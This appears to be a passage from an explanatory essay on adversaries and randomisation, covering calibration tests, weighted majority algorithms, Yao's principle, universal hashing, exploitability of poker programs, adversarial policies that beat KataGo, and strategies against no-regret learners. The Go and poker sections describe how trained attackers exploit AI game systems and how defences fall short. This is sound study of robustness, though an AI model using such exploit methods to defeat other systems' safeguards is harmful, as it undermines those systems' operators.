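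A less extreme adversary can also defeat calibration. In the one-page paper *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) let the chance of rain depend on the forecast *x*. The chance is *x* + ½ when *x* is at most ½, and 1 − *x* when *x* is higher. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 30%. No forecast matches the chance it produces. Dawid had shown that Bayesians always expect their own forecasts to be calibrated, and had doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration whatever happened. Oakes's example proves that no prior can guarantee it.

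A forecaster who randomises can escape, as Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration*. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a particularly simple method. Suppose the allowed forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster records the error so far, which is how often it actually rained minus the forecast. Each day the forecaster does the following:

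1. If some forecast has an error of zero, use it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. There is always such a pair, because a 0% forecast can only err by being too low and a 100% forecast by being too high.
3. Pick one of the two at random, giving the one with the smaller error a proportionally higher probability.

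For example, suppose it has rained on 60% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 40% of the days with a 50% forecast. The errors are +20 and −10 points, so the forecaster chooses 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the 40% forecast's record and improve the 50% forecast's record, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains. In the long run, the expected average error is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or five points here.

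The adversary may know the forecasting method and every past forecast, but it has to choose today's weather before learning the forecaster's random choice for the day. Foster and Hart point out that "forecasting" is a misnomer, since the method only keeps the past record calibrated and predicts nothing about tomorrow.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore pass a calibration test. The test is now the fixed rule, and the forecaster is the adversary, choosing forecasts to pass it.

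Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result from calibration to a much wider class of tests. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomised forecasting method that uses no knowledge of the weather also passes with probability at least 95% on every possible sequence of outcomes.

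The proof uses a version of the minimax theorem. If Nature announced its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass. The theorem implies that the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement by randomising suitably. Foster and Vohra (2011) add in their survey *Calibration* that Nature gains nothing by randomising over distributions, because a mixture of distributions is itself a distribution that the forecaster could have reported.

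One way for employers to identify a real expert despite the theorem is to compare forecasters instead of passing or failing them one at a time. If dry and rainy days alternate, someone who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who says 0% for every dry day and 100% for every rainy one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. Foster and Hart recommend it in *Calibeating* because it distinguishes between such forecasters. But a forecaster's score alone can't show that they are an expert, because the lowest score an expert could achieve depends on how predictable the weather is.

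Another way is to make cheating computationally hard. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving difficult problems, such as factoring a large number. The outcomes may spell out the number followed by its factors, and the test fails anyone who didn't give the correct factors a high probability. A forecaster who knows how the sequence arises can pass easily. By Sandroni's theorem, a method of cheating still exists, but it may take far too long to carry out. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that some tests defeat every ignorant forecaster, but these tests require both the actual record and the predictions the forecaster would have made after events that did not happen.

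### The weighted majority algorithm

Randomising also improves guarantees for a predictor who takes advice. Suppose *N* experts each predict yes or no in every round, and nobody knows which is best. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm starts every expert with a weight of 1 and predicts the answer with more total weight behind it. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a penalty factor *β*, such as ½.

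Let *M* be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes, and *m* the number the best expert makes. The best expert's final weight is *βᵐ*, so the total weight *W* is at least that. Whenever the algorithm errs, experts with at least half the weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most (1 + *β*)/2 of what it was. Since the total starts at *N*,

*βᵐ* ≤ *W* ≤ *N* ((1 + *β*)/2)ᴹ.

Taking logarithms gives

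*M* ≤ (*m* ln(1/*β*) + ln *N*) / ln(2/(1 + *β*)).

The randomised version uses the same weights but predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight on "yes". If experts with a share *ℓ* of the weight are wrong in some round, the algorithm errs with probability *ℓ*, and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − (1 − *β*)*ℓ*, which is at most *e*^(−(1 − *β*)*ℓ*). The sum of *ℓ* over all rounds is the expected number of mistakes, E[*M*], so

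*βᵐ* ≤ *N e*^(−(1 − *β*)E[*M*]), and therefore E[*M*] ≤ (*m* ln(1/*β*) + ln *N*) / (1 − *β*).

If the best of 10 experts makes 20 mistakes and the penalty factor is ½, the deterministic bound is 56.2 mistakes and the randomised bound is 32.3. A milder penalty helps when the best expert makes many mistakes. As the penalty factor *β* approaches 1, the multiple of *m* falls towards 2 in the deterministic bound and towards 1 in the randomised bound. Schapire and Dudík show how to choose *β* so that the expected number of mistakes is at most *m* + √(2*m* ln *N*) + ln *N*. If the best of 10 experts makes 2,000 mistakes, this bound is about 2,098, compared with 2,777 for a penalty factor of ½.

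The improvement comes from close votes, and an adversary can make every vote close. When experts with 55% of the weight are wrong, the deterministic version always errs, while the randomised version errs 55% of the time. When experts with only 10% of the weight are wrong, the deterministic version is right, but the randomised version still errs 10% of the time.

On an ordinary sequence, randomising may make little difference. Sauerwald (2022), in *Online Learning with Experts*, works through ten rounds with three experts and a penalty factor of ½. The best expert makes three mistakes, the deterministic algorithm makes five, and the randomised version would make about 4.5 on average.

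### The dispute over randomness

These bounds led to a long argument about whether randomness is ever useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, was suspicious of the improvement. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he noted that both versions receive the same data and give the experts the same weights. They differ only in the last step, where the randomised version sometimes chooses the prediction that the evidence favours less. Normally this is a mistake. If 70% of the cards in a deck are blue, someone who always bets on blue wins 70% of the time, while someone who randomly bets on blue 70% of the time wins only 58%.

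Yudkowsky's explanation is that the bounds assume an environment that can foresee everything about the algorithm except its random bits. If the adversary also knows those bits, the better bound no longer holds. He concluded that randomness helps only against an opponent who can otherwise predict you, and that the deterministic version should do better on real problems, which usually don't involve such an opponent. A commenter simulated experts with independent errors and found that the deterministic version did do better.

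He also objected that comparing two upper bounds proves little, because a better proof might lower the first one. That is correct in general, but here a better proof could not close the gap. Suppose one of the ten experts always says yes and another always says no. An adversary who contradicts a deterministic algorithm for 40 rounds causes 40 mistakes, and one of those two experts has made at most 20. So no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 40 mistakes when the best expert makes up to 20, while the randomised algorithm guarantees at most 32.3 mistakes in expectation.

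The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, replying in the comments, conceded that randomising can't help when the distribution of inputs is fixed. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its average result is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who sided with Aaronson in *The Power of Noise* (2014), called this argument "pretty iron-clad". Yudkowsky accepted that randomness is useful in cryptography, and in rock-paper-scissors against a cleverer player. He told Aaronson that he did not dispute the mathematics, only the phrase "worst case", which he wanted replaced with a description of an all-knowing adversary who can read everything except the random bits.

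People disagree about what to do when the distribution of inputs is unknown. Aaronson said that theorists assume a hostile environment because they don't presume to know which inputs will come up, not because they believe anyone is out to get them. He gave the example of a string of *n* bits in which exactly a quarter are ones, all in the left half or all in the right. The task is to find out which half. With 1,000 bits, any deterministic method may have to look at 251 of them. A method that checks random positions finds a one after about four tries on average, however the ones are arranged.

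Several commenters objected that this compares a worst case with an average. If the ones fall at random within their half, a deterministic method that alternates between the halves also needs only about four tries. But its average relies on that assumption about the string. The randomised method doesn't need the assumption, because its average is taken only over its own random choices.

Yudkowsky thought that any environment too structured to treat as random probably has structure worth exploiting. He argued that once programmers know a probability distribution that reflects this structure, they should work from it. Aaronson replied that this was "an enormous 'once'", since people who write software usually have only a vague idea of what inputs it will receive. Steinhardt added that a program that relies on a particular distribution is hard to reuse, because nobody can check from a single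 input whether the distribution is right, and every other program that calls it has to respect the same assumption.

Ordinary data can also trigger a rule's worst case by accident. A simple quicksort that always uses the first item as its pivot is slowest on lists that are already sorted, which programs often produce. A programmer who knew this could choose a better pivot rule, as Yudkowsky would recommend, but choosing the pivot at random protects one who hasn't thought of the problem.

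Yudkowsky's conclusion is also slightly too narrow, because randomness can help where there is no opponent. One commenter imagined two identical players who can't communicate and who both win if one chooses A and the other chooses B. If they follow the same deterministic rule, they always choose the same option and lose, but if each tosses a coin, they win half the time. In Steinhardt's example, a seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the item, each gains $50 on average.

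In practice, most "random" programs use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure whose output has no pattern that ordinary data is likely to match. Yudkowsky asked Steinhardt for a realistic case, with no intelligent adversary, in which a decent modern generator would not be random enough. Another commenter answered that no practical example was known, and that this was why theorists conjecture that P = BPP. The conjecture implies that a fast deterministic algorithm can solve any yes-or-no problem that a fast randomised one can. Aaronson shared the intuition but stressed that nobody had proved it.

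### Yao's principle

A theorem that the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977 relates the two kinds of average in this dispute, over inputs and over an algorithm's own random choices. Let *c(A, x)* be the cost of running algorithm *A* on input *x*. For any randomised algorithm *R* and any distribution *π* over inputs,

max over *x* of E[*c(R, x)*] ≥ min over deterministic *A* of E[*c(A, x)*], with *x* drawn from *π* on the right.

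The left side is the expected cost of *R* on its worst input. The right side is the lowest average cost of any deterministic algorithm when inputs come from *π*. The inequality holds because *R*'s expected cost on its worst input is at least its average cost under *π*, and, by the argument that Aaronson conceded, some deterministic algorithm does at least as well as *R* under *π*. If there are finitely many algorithms and inputs, the two sides are equal for the best *R* and the hardest *π*, by the minimax theorem.

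Yao's principle lets a theorist prove a limit on all randomised algorithms by finding one hard distribution. In Aaronson's problem, exactly one of four bits is a one, and the task is to determine which half contains it. A deterministic method may need two looks. A randomised method can start with a random bit, which is the one a quarter of the time. If it isn't, looking at the other bit in the same half gives the answer. The average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2 = 1.75 looks, whichever of the four strings the adversary chooses.

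No method can beat this. If the four strings are equally likely, the first look of any deterministic method finds the 1 with probability ¼. Otherwise the 1 could still be in either half, so the method needs at least one more look. Every deterministic method therefore averages at least 1.75 looks, and by Yao's principle every randomised method averages at least 1.75 on its worst string. Randomising saves a quarter of a look here and about 247 looks in the 1,000-bit version.

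### Secret hash functions

Universal hashing, which Carter and Wegman introduced in the 1970s, applies the same idea to the attacks on hash tables. The user draws the hash function at random from a family in which, for any two different keys, the chance that the drawn function puts them in the same bucket is at most 1/*b*, where *b* is the number of buckets.

A small example has seven buckets, and each key is a pair of digits (*x*, *y*) from 0 to 6. The user secretly draws two digits from the same range, *r* and *s*, and puts each key in the bucket given by the remainder when *rx* + *sy* is divided by 7. The keys (2, 5) and (4, 1) collide exactly when *r* and 2*s* have the same remainder. This is true of 7 of the 49 possible pairs (*r*, *s*), so the chance of a collision is one in seven. The same calculation gives one in seven for any two different keys.

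An attacker who doesn't know *r* and *s* can't choose keys that are likely to collide more often than this. If they insert 90,000 keys, the number in the attack on Perl, into 90,000 buckets, each key shares its bucket with fewer than one other on average, whichever keys they choose. If they know that *r* and *s* are both 1, they can fill one bucket with (0, 0), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on.

This guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses the keys without learning anything about the function. *Defending Hash Tables from Algorithmic Complexity Attacks with Resource Burning* (Chakraborty, Saia and Young, 2024) describes how secrecy can fail. An attacker may work out the function from side channels, which are clues a system leaks unintentionally, or break into one of several machines that share it. Attackers can also find colliding keys by trial and error, even if the function is cryptographically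 strong.

In the small example, a single collision can reveal enough of the secret for an attack. Suppose an attacker notices that looking up (2, 5) takes longer when (4, 1) is in the table, and infers that the two share a bucket. Then *r* must equal 2*s*, up to a multiple of 7, so the bucket depends only on *s*(2*x* + *y*). All keys for which 2*x* + *y* leaves the same remainder when divided by 7 collide, so the attacker can fill a bucket with keys such as (0, 2), (1, 0) and (3, 3) without learning *s*.

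Chakraborty and colleagues propose a defence that does not rely on secrecy. Anyone who uses the table has to do work, such as solving a computational puzzle, in proportion to how far down a chain the item lies. Building a chain of *d* items takes an attacker about *d*²/2 units of work, while an honest user whose item is at the end does about *d* units. A chain of 1,000 items would take the attacker about 500,000 units. Their analysis assumes the attacker knows everything about the table and can place items in any bucket.

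### When the adversary sees the random choices

A hash function is vulnerable to leaks because the user draws it once and keeps using it. But the randomised forecaster makes a new random choice every day, so the adversary can't learn anything about today's choice from yesterday's forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, say this research usually models nature as an adaptive adversary that sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation.

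Dawid's rule defeats the forecaster again if the adversary sees today's forecast before choosing the weather. The adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, even if the forecaster chose that forecast at random. Foster and Hart compare this with a zero-sum game, in which a mixed strategy stops being optimal once the opponent knows which move it has produced.

Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can do without randomness if the test is slightly more lenient. Ordinary calibration scores forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% separately. Under Dawid's rule, it rains after every forecast of 49.9% and never after one of 50.1%, so both look badly wrong. A smoothed test pools forecasts that are close together. A forecaster who alternates between these two is then roughly right, since it rains on half of the days with a forecast near 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic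 method passes every such smoothed test in the long run, even if the adversary sees each forecast first. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses little, since they would treat 49.9% and 50.1% alike anyway. However, the forecaster's daily calculation may be much harder.

In other problems, a random choice remains in effect until the adversary's next move. Suppose a cache holds 100 of a computer's 101 pages, and on every miss the program must remove a page to make room. Each round of requests covers 100 different pages and ends just before a request for the remaining one. On a miss, the program removes a page at random from the cached pages not yet requested in the current round.

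In every round after the first, the first request is a miss. An oblivious adversary fixed its sequence beforehand, so from then on it has to guess which page is missing. Its chance of requesting the missing page is 1/100 with the next new page, 1/99 with the one after, and so on up to ½. The expected total is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 misses per round. An adaptive adversary can request the missing page every time, as in the earlier two-page example, so it causes 100 misses per round. Someone who knew the whole sequence in advance could keep it to about one miss per round.

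Ben-David and colleagues proved a general limit on how much randomising helps online algorithms, which must respond to each request before seeing the next. An online algorithm is *c*-competitive if its expected cost is never more than *c* times the adversary's cost of handling the same requests, apart from a fixed amount. For the most powerful adversary they considered, the adaptive offline one, that cost is calculated at the end, using the best plan made with full hindsight. If a randomised algorithm is *c*-competitive against this adversary, then some deterministic algorithm is too. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020), in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, note that researchers therefore don't consider randomised algorithms against it.

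Suppose the number of requests is limited, and the algorithm and the adversary take turns, each seeing everything the other has done, as in chess. Either the algorithm has a deterministic strategy that keeps its cost within *c* times the adversary's, or the adversary has a strategy that pushes the cost above that limit whatever the algorithm does. In the second case, tossing coins doesn't help the algorithm, because the adversary's strategy works against every sequence of responses the coins could produce. Randomising can help against an oblivious adversary, which can't react to those responses, just as it helps in rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time.

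The theorem guarantees that a deterministic algorithm exists, but the proof doesn't construct one. Ben-David and colleagues treated computing one as a separate problem and showed that it is possible in very general cases.

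## What an opponent gains by knowing your strategy

An opponent who knows the probabilities behind a player's random moves can often exploit them, even without being able to predict the next move. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this can play paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 per round.

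This gain is the strategy's exploitability. In a zero-sum game, let *u(τ, σ)* be the opponent's average winnings when it plays strategy *τ* against strategy *σ*, and let *v* be the value of the game to the opponent, which is what it wins when both sides play as well as possible. Then

exploitability of *σ* = max over *τ* of *u(τ, σ)* − *v*.

The rules of rock-paper-scissors are the same for both players, so *v* is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each throw a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

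Exploitability is a worst-case measure, and it can rank strategies differently from their results against ordinary opponents. Always playing paper is as exploitable as always playing rock, but it wins 0.25 per round against the player above. The equal mix wins nothing on average against anybody. (Some strategies trade part of the mix's safety for gains against weak opponents.)

### Poker programs

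In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Players can bet any number of their remaining chips. Before each hand, one player must place a fixed bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. The players swap these roles after every hand, so the value of the game is zero.

The no-limit poker game used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. When the rules fix the size of each bet, there are only about 10¹⁴. A program called Cepheus essentially solved that smaller game in 2015, using over 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage. The best no-limit programs of the time solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During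 a match, they looked up the most similar situation in the simplified game and played the strategy calculated for it.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from such programs by knowing their strategies. Their method, local best response, can ask how likely the program would be to take each action with any given hand. It can't see which hand the program actually holds. It plays as follows:

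1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. For each available bet, calculate how often the program would fold, and how often local best response would beat the hands that don't fold. Assume that nobody bets again.
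4. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is positive.

For example, say the pot holds 10 chips and local best response can stay in for free. It has a 40% chance of winning, so checking (staying in without betting) is worth 4 chips. If it bets 10, the program will fold with 60% of the hands it might hold, but local best response will win only a quarter of the time against the rest. The bet is worth

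0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5,

so local best response bets. It makes money here by knowing how often the program folds.

Local best response follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than the best possible counter-strategy. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error. The bound may be loose, because the method looks only one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling tested the method against a player who always calls. The best counter-strategy waits for all the shared cards and then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those, so if each player starts with 200 big blinds, it gains ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 per hand when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything too early, and 49 when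 it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet.

The table shows its average winnings against real programs, in big blinds per hand. In the last two columns, it placed no bets until the third round. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, and the two versions of Hyperborean were earlier entries from the University of Alberta.

| Program | Fold or call only | Also two bet sizes | 56 bet sizes |
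|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Test program that did not group hands | −0.42 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to local best response. They would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses one big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest of the time, or 0.75 on average. Yet the matches between the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, over a hundred times less than any of the tested programs lost to this informed opponent.

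Most of the programs' losses came from treating different hands as if they were the same. The programs' simplified games almost always included the two bet sizes in the middle column, a bet equal to the pot and a bet of everything, so the programs already had strategies for those bets. The program in the last row distinguished every hand and did well against those bets, but it had no room for other sizes and did worse when its opponent used them.

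Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but local best response beat Act1 by less than it beat Slumbot. Losses to local best response are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't prove that Act1 was less exploitable.

These results cover programs from 2013 to 2016, but not the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8. DeepStack and Libratus, which appeared in January 2017, worked out much of their play during the hand instead of looking everything up in a simplified game. Libratus beat four leading professionals, and local best response lost money to DeepStack. That loss doesn't show that DeepStack was unexploitable, because local best response can lose to an exploitable program. It lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to the program that didn't group hands, although an exact best response using the same bets would have won 0.09.

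### Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The strongest Go programs have been far better than any human for years. KataGo, the strongest with public code, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits" per move.

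Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program would have modeled its opponent as a player like itself. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

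The first program trained this way exploited a quirk of scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the program lost all 1,000 games against it.

They repeated the training against the modified KataGo, and the new program found a different weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker places a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has built. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it doesn't detect the danger. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

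This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. If the players alternate colours, each side would win half the games under optimal play, so a 97% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. The attacker needed about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, or 10% by a later estimate of KataGo's total.

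The attacking program beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues had argued that such loops should disappear among very strong players in games such as Go.

The program relied heavily on knowledge of its particular opponent. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, because it still chose its moves as if they would play like KataGo. A human could adapt the idea more easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

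Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the Go program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that the Go world had mostly expected him to lose. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead, so the match tested KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its exploitability.

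### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to train away a weakness that a beginner can learn to avoid. They trained new attackers against each defended program, and these attackers always used 600 search visits per move.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who introduced it in December 2022. A small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, began from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo searching only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and got its win rate back up to 47% against the same version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same to versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more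 of this training.

Another attack, which does not use a ring, sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid it because the capture would recreate an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule forbade.

For the second defence, the researchers started with the original KataGo and the original attacker, then trained the defender and the attacker in turn, each against the latest version of the other, for nine rounds. Each defender soon learned to beat the attacker it trained against and all the earlier ones. But the last attacker could still beat the last defender, and so could a new attacker, which the researchers trained from an early version of the original attacker without using any of the intermediate defenders.

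For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it. After more training, the attacker won most games.

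| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
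| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last attacker in the race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

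The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and no new attacker won as often at that level of search. The new attacker in the arms race won almost no games once the defender searched 4,096 visits. The last row is less alarming than it looks, since the attacker used more than four times as much computing as the defender. Most of that computing went into training the original attacker, though, and adapting it took less than training the defender.

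The arms race made the defender weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games. The researchers expected some loss of strength, because 18% of the defender's training games had been against the attackers.

Nearly all the successful attacks used some version of the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer classed both the new attack from the arms race and the one on the vision transformer as cyclic attacks. The versions differ in the ring's size and the arrangement of stones inside it. To a human, these differences are subtle and don't affect how hard the attack is to stop, but a defender trained on one version often failed against another. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn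 to attack or defend such rings properly.

They conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that defending against an attacker that can keep training is hard. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, so faster ways of finding attacks would let the defender train against many more. They also suggest letting the defender change while an attacker is still learning to beat it. In all these experiments, the defender stopped training before its final attackers started.

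### Opponents that learn by a known rule

A player who keeps learning has no fixed strategy to exploit, but its learning rule may be fixed and known. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game that two players repeat for *T* rounds. One player, the learner, follows a learning rule, and the other, the optimiser, knows what kind of rule it is.

Many common rules are mean-based, which roughly means that they favour whichever action has worked best so far. Each action has a running total of what it would have earned if the learner had played it in every round so far. In a game of *T* rounds, a rule is *γ*-mean-based if, whenever one action's total is more than *γT* behind another's, the learner plays the worse action with probability at most *γ*. For example, with *γ* = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, an action that is more than 100 points behind has at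 most a 1% chance of being played. A rule is mean-based if *γ* can shrink towards zero as the game gets longer. One example is the multiplicative weights method, a close relative of the randomised weighted majority algorithm.

Such rules can also have low external regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A learner is "no-regret" if its external regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

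To measure what the optimiser gains by knowing the rule, Deng and colleagues compare its winnings with the Stackelberg value. This is the most the optimiser could get in a single round if it publicly committed to a strategy, possibly a random mixture, and the learner then responded in its own best interest. Under this definition, a learner with several equally good responses chooses the one the optimiser prefers.

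In the main example, the optimiser chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell below gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 replaces the original's √*γ*, a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 whatever the learner does. It can get 0 by playing Bottom exactly half the time, because Right is then a best response for the learner. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

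Suppose they play 1,000 rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the learner always plays the action with the highest running total, and we ignore ties. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
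| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.01 | 5, −500, 0 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 | 0, −495, 0 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −495, 0, 0 |

In the first half, Left gains a small lead and Mid falls 500 points behind. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left's lead disappears within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply in every round, but making up its first-half losses takes all 500 remaining rounds. The optimiser collects 2 in each of 495 rounds, a total of 990, or 0.99 per round over the whole game.

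Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every mean-based learner, including those that randomise, and that the optimiser's average approaches 1 as the game gets longer. The optimiser is an oblivious adversary, because its plan doesn't depend on anything the learner does during the game. Randomising hides the learner's individual moves but doesn't protect it, because the optimiser needs to know only which action has the highest total, and it controls the totals through its own choices.

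The optimiser does need to know when the game ends. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would come to have the learner's highest total, and the optimiser would lose 2 per round. The best plan for a given game steers the learner's totals along the most profitable path, but Deng and colleagues left open how to calculate that path in general.

The optimiser can also get close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, mean-based or not, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. It moves slightly away from the ideal commitment so that the response it wants becomes strictly best for the learner. In this game, it could play Bottom 49% of the time. The learner then earns 0 from Right, −0.02 from Mid and about −0.48 from Left. A no-regret learner must play Right in almost every round of a long enough game, and the optimiser averages about −0.04. Playing Bottom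 closer to half the time brings the optimiser's average closer to 0, though the learner may take longer to settle on Right.

### Where the extra gain is impossible

In a constant-sum game, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, the optimiser can't do better than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner in the long run. The optimiser can gain more only if the learner gets less, and the regret guarantee sets a minimum on what the learner gets.

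Suppose the optimiser plays rock 500 times, paper 250 times and scissors 250 times in 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Always playing paper would have earned the learner 250, so a learner with low regret must earn nearly that much, whatever order the throws came in. No choice of frequencies can push the learner far below zero, because against any throw one reply wins, one loses and one draws. The totals for always playing rock, paper or scissors therefore add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more. The same argument works in any constant-sum game, because whatever frequencies the optimiser uses, some single action earns the learner at least the game's value.

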